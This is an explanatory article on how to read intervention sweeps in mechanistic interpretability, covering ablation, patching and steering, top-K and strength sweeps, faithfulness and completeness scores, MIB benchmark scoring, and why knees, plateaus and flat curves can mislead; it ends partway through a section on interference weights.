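# Reading intervention sweeps in interpretability: knees, plateaus and flat curves

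## What does an intervention sweep plot?

In an intervention sweep, researchers alter progressively more of a neural network's internal activity, or alter one part of it progressively more strongly, and record how the output changes at each step. They plot the results as a curve, with the size of the intervention on the horizontal axis and the model's behaviour on the vertical axis. Sweeps are a common tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained machine-learning models. Researchers can often read information from a model's internal state without knowing whether it influences the output. Changing that information and measuring the output tests this more directly.

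### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which are made of a stack of layers. Each token position has a residual stream, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the stream after any layer equals the initial encoding of the input plus the sum of everything the layers up to that point have written. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask what a single part of the model contributed to it.

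Each layer writes to the stream in two steps. First, its attention heads, which work in parallel, move information between token positions. Then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the stream at each position separately. The MLP's hidden units are called neurons, and each one produces a single number, its activation.

Many neurons respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader. Researchers have therefore trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit is called an SAE feature, and researchers hope it stands for one concept. How much SAE features help is disputed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that on a grammar task, sets of neurons could do the same job as sets of SAE features and be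 just as small. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found SAE features no better than the raw dimensions of the activations for locating specific concepts.

A component is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on: an attention head, a neuron, an edge (a connection that carries one part's output to another), an SAE feature, or a direction in the residual stream. Twenty attention heads make up a much larger share of a small model than twenty neurons do, so a curve plotted against "number of components" means little unless the reader knows which kind was counted.

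### Three interventions on one prompt

Intervening on a model means changing some of its activations while it runs and letting the rest of the computation proceed as usual. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model completes with "Rome". Suppose a researcher suspects that one MLP matters for this answer.

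Ablation replaces the MLP's output with an uninformative value, such as zeros or the average output over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda regard the average as slightly more principled, since a zero activation has no special meaning in the model. If the score for "Rome" drops, the MLP was contributing to it. But the MLP's output may hold several facts at once, such as that the text is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location, and ablation removes all of them.

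Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the MLP's output, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the saved output pasted in. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" is evidence that the MLP helps process the landmark. Pasting in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead test whether the MLP handles language. Patching in the Louvre output also removes the original information about the landmark, so researchers count it as a form of ablation, called resample ablation. They can also patch in the other direction, pasting activations from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run to find which ones bring "Rome" back.

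Steering adds something. The researcher might average the residual stream at some layer over many prompts about Parisian landmarks, subtract the average over prompts about Roman ones, and keep the difference as a direction, *v*. While the model processes the Colosseum prompt, the researcher replaces the stream *h* with

*h* + α*v*,

where α is the steering strength. With a suitable α the model may answer "Paris".

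Some studies use α as a multiplier instead. Arora and colleagues multiply a neuron's existing activation by α, so α = 1 leaves the model unchanged and α = 0 is zero ablation. In the additive formula, the model is unchanged at α = 0. It helps to find the strength that leaves the model unchanged before reading anything else off a strength curve.

### The horizontal axis: how many, or how strongly

Along the bottom of the plot runs either the number of components or the strength of the intervention.

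To vary the number of components they intervene on, researchers first rank the components, usually by an attribution score, which estimates each one's effect on the output. They then intervene on the top K for increasing K, which is called a top-K sweep. K is often given as a percentage, and the steps are seldom even. Mueller and colleagues, for example, test circuits containing 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of a model's connections. (A circuit is a subset of components, with the connections among them, that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task.) A top-K sweep tests how concentrated the behaviour is, meaning how much of it the few highest-ranked components account for, and the result always depends on the ranking.

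A strength sweep holds the components fixed and varies the strength α. It tests whether a neuron or direction can change the behaviour, which way, and over what range of α. Arora and colleagues did this with a single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". They varied α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and plotted the probabilities of the capital (Austin), the state (Texas) and the city in the question (Dallas). In most of the examples, steering the neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

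That is a striking effect for one neuron, but it doesn't show how many other neurons have an effect as large. The effect of steering a direction in the residual stream is even weaker evidence of how many components are involved, because every earlier head and MLP has written to the stream. A strong response is compatible with one source or with hundreds.

Raw values of α are not comparable across models or layers because typical activations differ in size. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers generated prose between calm and storm, therefore expresses strength as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. It tests eight values of this ratio, from 0.05 to 0.5.

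A few studies vary both the number of components edited and the strength of the edit. *DV-Lens* (2026), which edits columns of a model's weights rather than its activations, applies each edit to eight nested fractions of a single ranking of columns. It chooses the strength by testing six values, from 0.25 to 8, with 0.2 per cent of the columns edited, then uses that strength for every other fraction. Its curve against the number of columns edited therefore shows the effect at only one strength, and might well have had a different shape at another.

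### Removing the top K, or keeping only the top K

In a removal sweep, researchers ablate the K highest-ranked components and leave the rest of the model intact, which tests whether those components are necessary. In a keep-only sweep, they ablate everything except those K, which tests whether the K components are sufficient.

Removing a component and keeping only that component can give different impressions of its importance, as two toy cases adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda show. In the first, either of two attention heads can produce the answer alone, so removing one changes nothing and keeping only one is enough. A removal sweep on its own would make these heads look irrelevant to the answer. In the second case, the answer requires both heads, so the model fails if either is removed or only one is kept.

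Arora and colleagues therefore plot both curves. The model's task is to choose the right verb form after openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". The keep-only curve shows faithfulness, the share of the full model's task score that the kept components recover. The removal curve shows completeness, for which lower values are better because they mean that little of the behaviour survives without the chosen components. With their preferred attribution method, both curves came close to ideal at about 200 neurons.

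Restoring a component and keeping only that component are both called tests of sufficiency, but they can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which turns the combination into "Prize". If a researcher runs the model on random words and pastes in the neuron's activation from the original prompt, the model still outputs "Prize", because the pasted activation already includes the effect of the head. A keep-only sweep has to keep the head as well to get "Prize", because the neuron must compute its activation from its inputs.

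### The vertical axis: what counts as an effect

A token's logit is the model's raw score for it as the next token. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". This difference can be converted into odds. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), where the model has to pick one of two names, the average difference of about 3.5 makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the other. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and these additions translate roughly into additions to the logit difference, so partial contributions remain visible. However, the logit difference can rise either because the correct answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. An intervention that merely damages the model can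 lower the wrong answer's logit, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate logits too.

Probability is easier to understand than logit difference, but plotting it can mislead. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the correct one from 27 to 73 per cent, while the same two-unit gain from 4 to 6 raises it from 98.2 to 99.8. Steady contributions to the logit difference can therefore look like a sudden jump followed by almost no change. The choice of metric also affects which parts look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports patching experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL where the last token of the subject stood out by a ratio of 4.33 on the probability scale and 1.22 on the logit difference.

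Accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, is coarser still, because changing a component affects it only if some answers switch between right and wrong. But it is often what people ultimately care about. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) scales down part of a Llama model's weights by a multiplier fixed in advance and measures accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy falls from 57.8 per cent with the weights unchanged to 53.9 per cent at a multiplier of 0.75 and 46.8 per cent at 0.5.

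All these measures are based on chosen answers, whereas the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole next-token distribution with the original one. It is zero when the two match. It detects changes that a logit difference misses, including cases where removing a component improves the score, but it also registers variation unrelated to the task.

Steering studies often aim to change a model's writing style. A style has no single correct token, so these studies generate text and have another language model grade it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) grades how strongly the text shows a trait and how coherent it is, and the first round of its search uses answers to five questions per setting. The resulting curve depends on the grading model as well as the steered model.

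### Two different plots called a Pareto curve

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto frontier. Interpretability papers use "Pareto frontier" for two kinds of plot with different criteria.

An intervention sweep can plot the size of the intervention against its effect, or against how much of the model's performance it recovers. Smaller interventions and larger effects are better. Heimersheim and Nanda call it more impressive to recover 80 per cent of performance with 1 per cent of the components than 90 per cent with 10 per cent. This is a value judgement, because the first circuit is smaller but the second recovers more. Both could lie on the Pareto frontier, whereas a circuit that needed 10 per cent of the components to recover 70 per cent would be dominated, since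 the other two recover more with no more components. No point on a single rising curve dominates another, because every increase in size also increases the effect. The frontier becomes informative when two rankings share a plot or when a curve turns down. Mueller and colleagues use it to compare methods of finding circuits over many circuit sizes.

The other plot shows the intended effect against side effects. Each point is a steering strength, but neither axis shows the strength itself. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measures the change in a target behaviour against losses on three general-ability benchmarks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strength of 4 shifts the behaviour by 60 points and lowers benchmark accuracy by 3 points, while a strength of 8 shifts the behaviour by 55 and lowers accuracy by 12. The stronger setting is dominated, because it has a smaller intended effect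 and a larger side effect. A strength of 2 that shifts the behaviour by 40 and lowers accuracy by 1 is not dominated, because it loses less accuracy than the other two. The unsteered model isn't dominated either, as long as every steered setting lowers accuracy.

An intervention that does well on one plot may do badly on the other. For example, a tiny set of neurons may control a behaviour and also half a dozen unrelated ones.

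### Knee, plateau and flat curve

A knee is the point on a curve after which further intervention adds much less effect than before. Researchers usually interpret an early knee in a top-K sweep as a sign that a few components are responsible for the behaviour. The 200 neurons reported by Arora and colleagues are a fairly strong example because the removal and keep-only curves agree. Still, an early knee mainly shows that this ranking identified a small set that produces the behaviour on the sentences tested. A further test is needed to determine whether a different small set would work as well.

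A plateau is a stretch where the curve stays level after it has risen. In a top-K sweep, people tend to take it to mean that everything relevant is already in the set. In a strength sweep, they tend to take it to mean that the effect has reached its maximum, or that the exact strength hardly matters. The appendix of *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes such a curve, in which steering works over a range of values of α and falls off at the extremes. But a curve may also level off because the measure is near its maximum. A probability of 99 per cent can hardly rise any further, whatever is happening inside the model.

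A flat sweep shows no detectable effect over the whole range tested. Researchers usually take this to mean that control is spread over many components or that it lies somewhere else, which are two different claims. A small case from the Dallas example shows how ambiguous "no effect" can be. Arora and colleagues sorted 23 neurons into six groups by apparent role and steered each group in turn. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer, but steering the "state" group did not, even though answering the question in two steps requires working out the state. Perhaps those neurons play no part in the choice of city, or perhaps steering them changed the scores too little to put a new answer on top. Measuring the logit difference between "Austin" and its nearest rival would help distinguish these two explanations.

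## How is a top-K sweep built and scored?

Many circuit studies use the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the correct next word is "Mary". In a keep-only sweep on this task, a researcher records how strongly the model still prefers "Mary" to "John" as K grows. Several of the researcher's decisions affect the shape of the resulting curve.

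### From a ranking to a curve

The researcher first chooses a unit to count. Circuit studies mostly count edges between attention heads and MLPs, and the number of edges depends more on a model's layout than on its size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports edge counts for two models from Pythia, a family of small open language models. Pythia-410m has 80,581 edges, while the larger Pythia-1b has 10,009 because it has fewer layers and heads. One per cent of the edges is about 806 in Pythia-410m and 100 in Pythia-1b.

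Comparing methods that use different units requires converting them to a common one. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues converts everything to edges. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that a kept head counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a kept dimension of its output counts as the matching fraction of each edge. Keeping 250 of 1,000 dimensions therefore counts as keeping a quarter of every outgoing edge.

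The conversion matters because keeping a whole component leaves far more of the model intact than keeping one of its edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit than when they kept only the selected edges. A plot that counts selected edges but leaves whole components running would make the circuit look much smaller than it is.

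Next comes the ranking. Each prompt needs a counterfactual partner, for example a sentence in which Mary does the giving, so that "John" becomes the right answer. The direct way to measure an edge's effect is to patch in the value it carries on the partner prompt and see how much the logit difference falls. Doing this for 80,000 edges takes 80,000 runs per prompt, so researchers often use an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP):

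score = (*a* − *a*′) · *g*

Here *a* is the value the edge carries on the original prompt, *a*′ is its value on the partner prompt, and *g* is the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with that value. A positive score means the edge helps the model give the right answer. The estimate is exact only if the logit difference changes linearly as the value moves from *a*′ to *a*. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a refinement by Hanna and colleagues (2024), averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

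The kept sets are nested, so the top 2 per cent of edges includes the top 1 per cent. The researcher measures the model's behaviour with each set, preferably on prompts not used in the ranking. Otherwise the curve may overstate the importance of edges that happened to matter for a few particular sentences. MIB has 10,000 IOI prompts for ranking, 10,000 for tuning the method, and two test sets of 1,000. One test set is private and contains names and objects absent from the public training and test data. But MIB has only 110 ranking prompts, and 50 in each test set, for a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects.

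### Faithfulness and completeness

A logit difference of 3 might be most of one model's preference and a small part of another's. Researchers therefore rescale the score using two reference points, the full model and the model with everything ablated:

faithfulness(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here, *m* is the chosen measure, usually the logit difference averaged over prompts. *N* is the full model, *C* is the model with only the circuit left intact, and ∅ is the model with every edge ablated. If *N* scores 4, *C* scores 3 and ∅ scores 0, faithfulness is 0.75.

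For a removal sweep, the researcher scores what is left when the circuit is gone:

completeness(*C*) = (*m*(*N*∖*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

*N*∖*C* is the full model with the circuit ablated, and lower values are better.

Neither measure has to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has four components that add 3, 2, 0.5 and −1.5 to the score, for a total of 4, and full ablation gives 0. Keeping only the components worth 3 and 2 gives a faithfulness of 5/4, or 1.25, because the component that lowers the score is missing. Keeping only that component gives −0.375. When Wang and colleagues mapped the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, they found attention heads that lower the correct name's score in this way. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.25 matches the full model no better than one with 0.75, although it scores higher on the task.

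Extreme values can also come from a small denominator. If the full model barely beats the fully ablated one, dividing by the difference between their scores magnifies every fluctuation. MIB includes only model-task pairs with at least 75 per cent accuracy, which makes a small denominator less likely.

When components' effects add up without interacting, faithfulness and completeness sum to 1, since whatever the circuit contributes is missing when it is removed. Any other sum shows that components interact. In the earlier toy cases, a circuit containing one of two interchangeable heads scores 1 on both measures, and a circuit containing one of two heads that are both required scores 0 on both.

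"Completeness" also has an older, stricter definition by Wang and colleagues, which *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives. For every subset *K* of the circuit, removing *K* from the circuit should leave about the same score as removing *K* from the full model. When *K* is the entire circuit, this compares *m*(∅) with *m*(*N*∖*C*), as the completeness formula above does, so the removal curve is one case of the stricter test. A circuit of 20 components has over a million subsets, so Wang and colleagues proposed ways of sampling them.

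### Two models with the same total score

Consider two invented models with 100 components each. In both, the components add up without interacting, the full score is 4 and full ablation gives 0. In the concentrated model, three components contribute 2.4, 0.8 and 0.4, and the other 97 share the remaining 0.4 equally. In the even model, every component contributes 0.04. With a perfect ranking, a keep-only sweep gives these values of faithfulness:

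| Components kept (K) | Concentrated model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The concentrated model has a knee at K = 3, after which seven more components add less than 0.01. The even model's curve is a straight line on a linear horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, which is often used when K covers several orders of magnitude, the same curve looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply at the end because of the axis scaling.

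The table also assumes that the researcher knows which components matter. If they ordered the concentrated model's components randomly and averaged the curve over many such orders, the average would be the even model's straight line.

### What the ablation puts in place of a component

The formula for faithfulness has no term for the type of ablation, but every ablated score in the formula depends on which type is used. Suppose a model scores 4 on a prompt that contains a certain cue, and the score comes from two components. Component A adds 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it isn't. Component B adds 3 on every prompt. A researcher proposes A alone as the circuit and tests it on the prompt with the cue.

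Zero ablation removes B's contribution, so the circuit scores 1, full ablation scores 0, and faithfulness is 0.25. Under resample ablation with a prompt that lacks the cue, B takes its value on that prompt, which is again 3. The circuit now scores 4, full ablation scores 3, and faithfulness is (4 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 1. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes the general case, in which leaving out a part of the model that is constant across the dataset can greatly reduce faithfulness under zero ablation but hardly affect it under resampling. Both results are correct, because component A can't produce the full score alone but does account for all of the difference that the cue makes.

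Mean ablation would give the same result as resampling here, because B's average is also 3. The two can differ when later parts of the model respond to an average that no real prompt produces. For example, a component that always outputs either 1 or −1 may have a mean of 0, and the layers that read from it may never have received a 0 in training.

The choice of partner prompt also affects the score. In MIB, the counterfactual inputs push the model towards the opposite answer, so a fully ablated model might score −4, rather than 0, where the full model scores 4. A circuit that favours neither answer scores 0, and its faithfulness is (0 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.5. A faithfulness of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit does half the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues used both kinds of partner. For a task in which the model copies a word from earlier in the prompt, they replaced the cue with random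 words, which favour no particular answer. For a grammar task, they switched the subject between singular and plural, which makes the other verb form correct.

Miller and colleagues drew attention to this dependence in 2024 in *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, writing that "the ablation determines the task". In the same year, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces a component with the constant that minimises the model's average loss on the task. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can give a lower average loss. Raw keep-only scores therefore tend to be better under optimal ablation, but the fully ablated baseline also improves, so the normalised curve may move either way.

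Recent circuit work has mostly settled on resampling from a paired prompt. Arad and colleagues scored every entry in the 2025 shared task that way, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to both find and evaluate circuits. They note that it gives an upper bound on how well a circuit performs alone, since the ablated edges still carry whatever the two prompts share.

### One number for a whole curve

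Mueller and colleagues rank methods by computing two scores from each faithfulness curve, which they measure at ten circuit sizes from 0.1 to 100 per cent of edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. Entrants to the shared task at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, submitted circuits at only nine sizes, because a circuit with all the edges is the full model and has a faithfulness of 1 by definition.

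The even model's CPR and CMD are both 0.50. The concentrated model has a CPR of about 0.94 and a CMD of about 0.06 over the benchmark sizes that 100 components allow.

When a circuit overshoots, meaning it prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does, its CPR improves but its CMD gets worse. Arad and colleagues report a CPR of 3.20 for EAP-IG on IOI in Google's open model Gemma-2 2B, so faithfulness averaged about 3 across the range of circuit sizes. They suggest using CPR to find components that make the model perform well, and CMD to explain everything the model does on a task, including what it does badly.

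Both scores also depend on the spacing of the horizontal axis. Suppose that one method's curve stays at 0 up to 0.5 per cent of edges and reaches 1 at 1 per cent, while another's stays at 0 up to 5 per cent and reaches 1 at 10 per cent. With a linear axis and straight lines between the measured points, the areas are

0.005 × ½ + 0.99 = 0.9925 for the jump at 1 per cent, and

0.05 × ½ + 0.90 = 0.925 for the jump at 10 per cent.

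The circuit at 10 per cent is ten times larger than the smaller one, but its CPR is only about 0.07 lower. Six of the ten sizes are at or below 5 per cent, the range of most interest, but that range covers only a twentieth of the axis. Half of the score comes from sizes between 50 and 100 per cent, which few people would still call circuits. On a logarithmic axis from 0.1 to 100 per cent, rescaled to a length of 1, the same two curves would score about 0.72 and 0.38. This would give the smaller circuit a clear lead, though the exact scores would depend on where the axis begins.

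The published scores indicate that MIB uses a linear axis. A circuit that recovers nothing at 50 per cent of edges and everything at 100 per cent would have a CMD of 0.75 on a linear axis and 0.95 on a logarithmic one. For randomly chosen circuits in the four language models, Arad and colleagues report CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75, close to the linear figure. In auto_circuit, a library for finding circuits, the function documented in *Area under curve* has a separate option for a logarithmic scale on each axis.

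Those random scores also show that real models are far from the additive toy models, where a random ranking would give a CMD of 0.50. In a real network, a random half of the edges recovers very little, presumably because many of them depend on missing edges.

### Which edges go into the circuit

The simplest way to build a circuit from edge scores is to keep the *n* highest-scoring edges. But an edge can only affect the answer if a chain of kept edges connects it to the output. A high-scoring edge into an MLP does nothing if the circuit contains no edge out of that MLP, yet it still counts towards the circuit's size. The greedy algorithm of Hanna and colleagues avoids this by working backwards from the output, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that feeds into a node already in the circuit. However, it may miss a valuable edge if the link between that edge and the output has a low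 score.

Selection methods vary even within the MIB benchmark. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe the usual method as greedy. Arad and colleagues report that for entrants who uploaded raw scores, the organisers took the top-ranked components at each size.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that selecting the top *n* edges can work very badly. On their copying task, they compared EAP-IG with ACDC, an older method that removes edges one at a time and measures the effect of each removal. At equal circuit sizes in the four larger Pythia models, the top-ranked EAP-IG edges recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC. They identify disconnected edges as a likely problem, but the comparison can't isolate that cause because ACDC also replaces the gradient estimate with real interventions, each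 made after the earlier removals have taken effect.

A second decision is whether to rank components by signed score or by absolute size. The four-component model above has contributions of 3, 2, 0.5 and −1.5. Ranking by signed score adds them in that order and gives faithfulness values of 0.75, 1.25, 1.375 and 1. Ranking by absolute size adds the −1.5 third and gives 0.75, 1.25, 0.875 and 1. The signed order has a larger area under the curve, while the absolute order stays closer to 1. MIB therefore uses signed ranking for CPR and absolute ranking for CMD. Signed ranking can produce a curve that rises well above 1 and then falls back, so it is worth checking for before proposing another explanation for that shape.

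Nikankin and colleagues found that absolute ranking may select too many negative edges, and tried three changes:

- They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute size.
- They recomputed the scores on resampled training data and dropped edges without a consistent sign. In GPT-2 Small on IOI, 9.1 per cent of edges had both positive and negative scores across ten samples.
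- They replaced the greedy algorithm with integer linear programming, which searches for the connected set of at most *k* edges with the highest total score.

The gains were mostly small. With the reserved share and integer programming together, CMD on the public IOI test set fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294 in GPT-2 Small and rose from 0.0658 to 0.0760 in Gemma-2. Integer programming found sets with much higher total scores than the greedy algorithm did, but those sets were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the attribution scores are poor estimates of the edges' true importance. Adding up scores also leaves out interactions between edges, so even perfect single-edge scores might not have solved the problem.

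Dropping inconsistent edges improved CPR but worsened CMD. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the IOI validation set, CPR rose from 2.26 to 2.62 (higher is better), and CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285 (lower is better). A curve tuned to one of these scores may therefore be of little use for judging the other.

Improving the ranking did more for CPR than improving the selection. Mondorf and colleagues, another team in the shared task, averaged the scores from four ranking methods. According to Arad and colleagues, this gave a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 Small on the private IOI test set. Plain EAP-IG scored 1.85, and the entry by Nikankin and colleagues, which used all three changes, scored 1.89.

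The ablation used to rank edges can matter as much as the ranking method. Arad and colleagues list versions of EAP that estimate the effect of replacing an edge's value with its mean, an optimal constant or its counterfactual value, and they evaluate all of them by counterfactual ablation. Ranking with the same ablation used for evaluation doesn't always give the best score. For GPT-2 Small on IOI, the counterfactual version does best, with a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for the mean and 0.30 for the optimal constant. But for Qwen-2.5 on the same task, the mean version has a CPR of 0.71 and the counterfactual version 0.26.

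### Choosing one circuit from the curve

To study a circuit in detail, a researcher has to choose its size. Bayat Makou and colleagues had no agreed target circuit for their copying task, so they chose from a frontier.

Their method, ACDC, uses a threshold instead of K. It removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than the threshold, as measured by KL divergence, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. They ran ACDC from scratch at each of 11 thresholds from 0.01 down to 0.000001, each about 2.5 times the next. Unlike the sets in a top-K sweep, the resulting circuits need not be nested, so a small circuit may contain edges that a larger one lacks.

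The researchers found each circuit using at most 256 training prompts and evaluated it on 225 others. They plotted the fraction of edges kept against the KL divergence from the full model and kept only the circuits on the Pareto frontier. They then discarded any circuit that retained less than 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy, had a KL divergence of 0.5 or more, or fell outside the size range they expected for that model. A person then chose one of the remaining thresholds for each model.

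For Pythia-410m, the chosen threshold was about 0.00025, which left 3,444 edges, or 4.3 per cent of the total. The circuit kept 97 per cent of the model's accuracy and had a KL divergence of 0.285. This divergence is over a thousand times the threshold because ACDC removed about 77,000 edges, and their small effects accumulated.

For Pythia-1.4b, the chosen circuit had 2.6 per cent of the edges and a KL divergence of 0.499, just inside the limit of 0.5. With a limit of 0.4 it would have failed, and the reported circuit would probably have been larger. The number of edges is also sensitive to the choice of threshold. In Pythia-410m, moving one step up or down from the chosen threshold gives circuits of 2,073 or 5,949 edges. The study's main comparison, which tests how well a circuit found on one set of words works on rarer or more common ones, is fairly robust to this choice. It changed by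 at most 5.5 percentage points over the same range in any of the five models.

All the chosen circuits also passed a removal test, in which ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to zero. This is weaker evidence than a completeness of zero would be, because the correct word may still have been the model's second-ranked prediction.

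## Does a knee show that a few components carry the behaviour?

Suppose a keep-only curve reaches a faithfulness of 0.9 with 3 of a model's 100 components and then barely rises. Most readers will conclude that those three components carry the behaviour and the other 97 hardly matter. They would be right about the concentrated toy model described earlier.

The conclusion that a few components carry the behaviour combines the claim that a small share of the components accounts for most of the effect with the claim that components divide into those that produce the behaviour and those that don't. An early knee can be good evidence for the first claim, as long as the bend doesn't come from the axis or the measure and the reader keeps in mind which units the researcher counted. It is much weaker evidence that there are two kinds of component.

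### Locating the knee

People who study trade-offs between competing objectives, such as risk and return in finance, also look for knees. Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2026), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, review ways of locating a knee and find no widely accepted quantitative definition. For two objectives, one family of methods draws a straight line between the ends of the curve and picks the point on the curve farthest from that line.

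This is easy to apply to a top-K sweep. For a model with *N* components whose faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, the line is *F* = *K*/*N*, and the knee is the *K* that maximises

*F*(*K*) − *K*/*N*.

With both axes scaled from 0 to 1, the perpendicular distance to the line is this gap divided by √2, so both are largest at the same *K*. In the concentrated model, the gap is 0.59, 0.78 and 0.87 at *K* = 1, 2 and 3, and falls to 0.81 by *K* = 10. The method therefore correctly puts the knee at *K* = 3.

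However, the method finds a knee on any curve that bends. In another invented model with 100 components, the second component contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on down to a hundredth. The contributions shrink smoothly, but the method puts the knee at K = 19, where faithfulness is 0.68, although the 19th component contributes only 5 per cent more than the 20th. If the researcher ends the plot at K = 50, the knee moves to K = 11. On a logarithmic horizontal axis, the curve is nearly straight and a reader would see no knee.

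Giovannelli and colleagues similarly report that most current methods for analysing trade-off curves return a point from the middle of the curve, whether or not the trade-off changes much there. One proposed remedy is to count a bend as a knee only if its angle exceeds a threshold, but users have to choose the threshold, and if they set it too high, no bend may qualify. Giovannelli and colleagues prefer to use rates of change. Their method needs functions with first and second derivatives, which a sweep measured at ten circuit sizes doesn't provide. A rough substitute is to compare the gain per component just before and just after the bend.

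Stretching an axis by a constant factor makes a bend look sharper or gentler without moving the farthest point. Switching to a logarithmic axis can move that point and even turn the bend upside down.

### Bends that come from the axis or the measure

On a logarithmic axis, the even toy model's curve looks almost flat until it rises steeply at the end. It passes through 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 at K = 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, which are almost equally spaced on that axis. The point farthest from the line joining the curve's ends is at about K = 21, this time below the line. A reader could easily think that nothing happens until some critical number of components is in place.

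A removal sweep of the same model is just as misleading on that axis. The remaining score is 0.99, 0.97, 0.9, 0.7 and 0 at the same five sizes, so the model appears to tolerate damage well and then suddenly fail. Both curves are straight lines on a linear axis.

The vertical axis can produce a bend too. Suppose each component adds 1 to the log-odds of the correct answer, which start at −6 with no components kept. (When there are only two possible answers, the log-odds equal the logit difference.)

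| Components kept (K) | Log-odds | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 4 | 98% |
| 12 | 6 | 99.8% |

The probability curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, and has a knee at about K = 9. The sixth component raises the probability by 23 percentage points, while the first and the twelfth each raise it by about 0.4 points. Yet the components are identical, so adding them in any order would produce the same curve, and whichever came sixth would look about 50 times as important as whichever came first.

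Accuracy makes this effect stronger, since on a single prompt it jumps from wrong to right as the log-odds cross zero. Over many prompts with different starting points, the jump spreads out but the S-shape remains. Plotting the logit difference next to the probability or accuracy shows whether the logit difference bends too.

### A real knee without two kinds of component

Some knees do show that a small share of the components accounts for most of the effect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provide an example from Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They studied a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters, small enough to examine almost completely. They rewrote its computation as about 331 million "virtual weights", each giving the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another. The units are input tokens, positions, output tokens and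 the features of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input.

All these connections have to pass through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide, so some of them exist only as by-products of others. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight "interference" if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, the largest weight from the token "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

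They measured each weight in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The loss measures, in nats, how badly the model predicts the next token.

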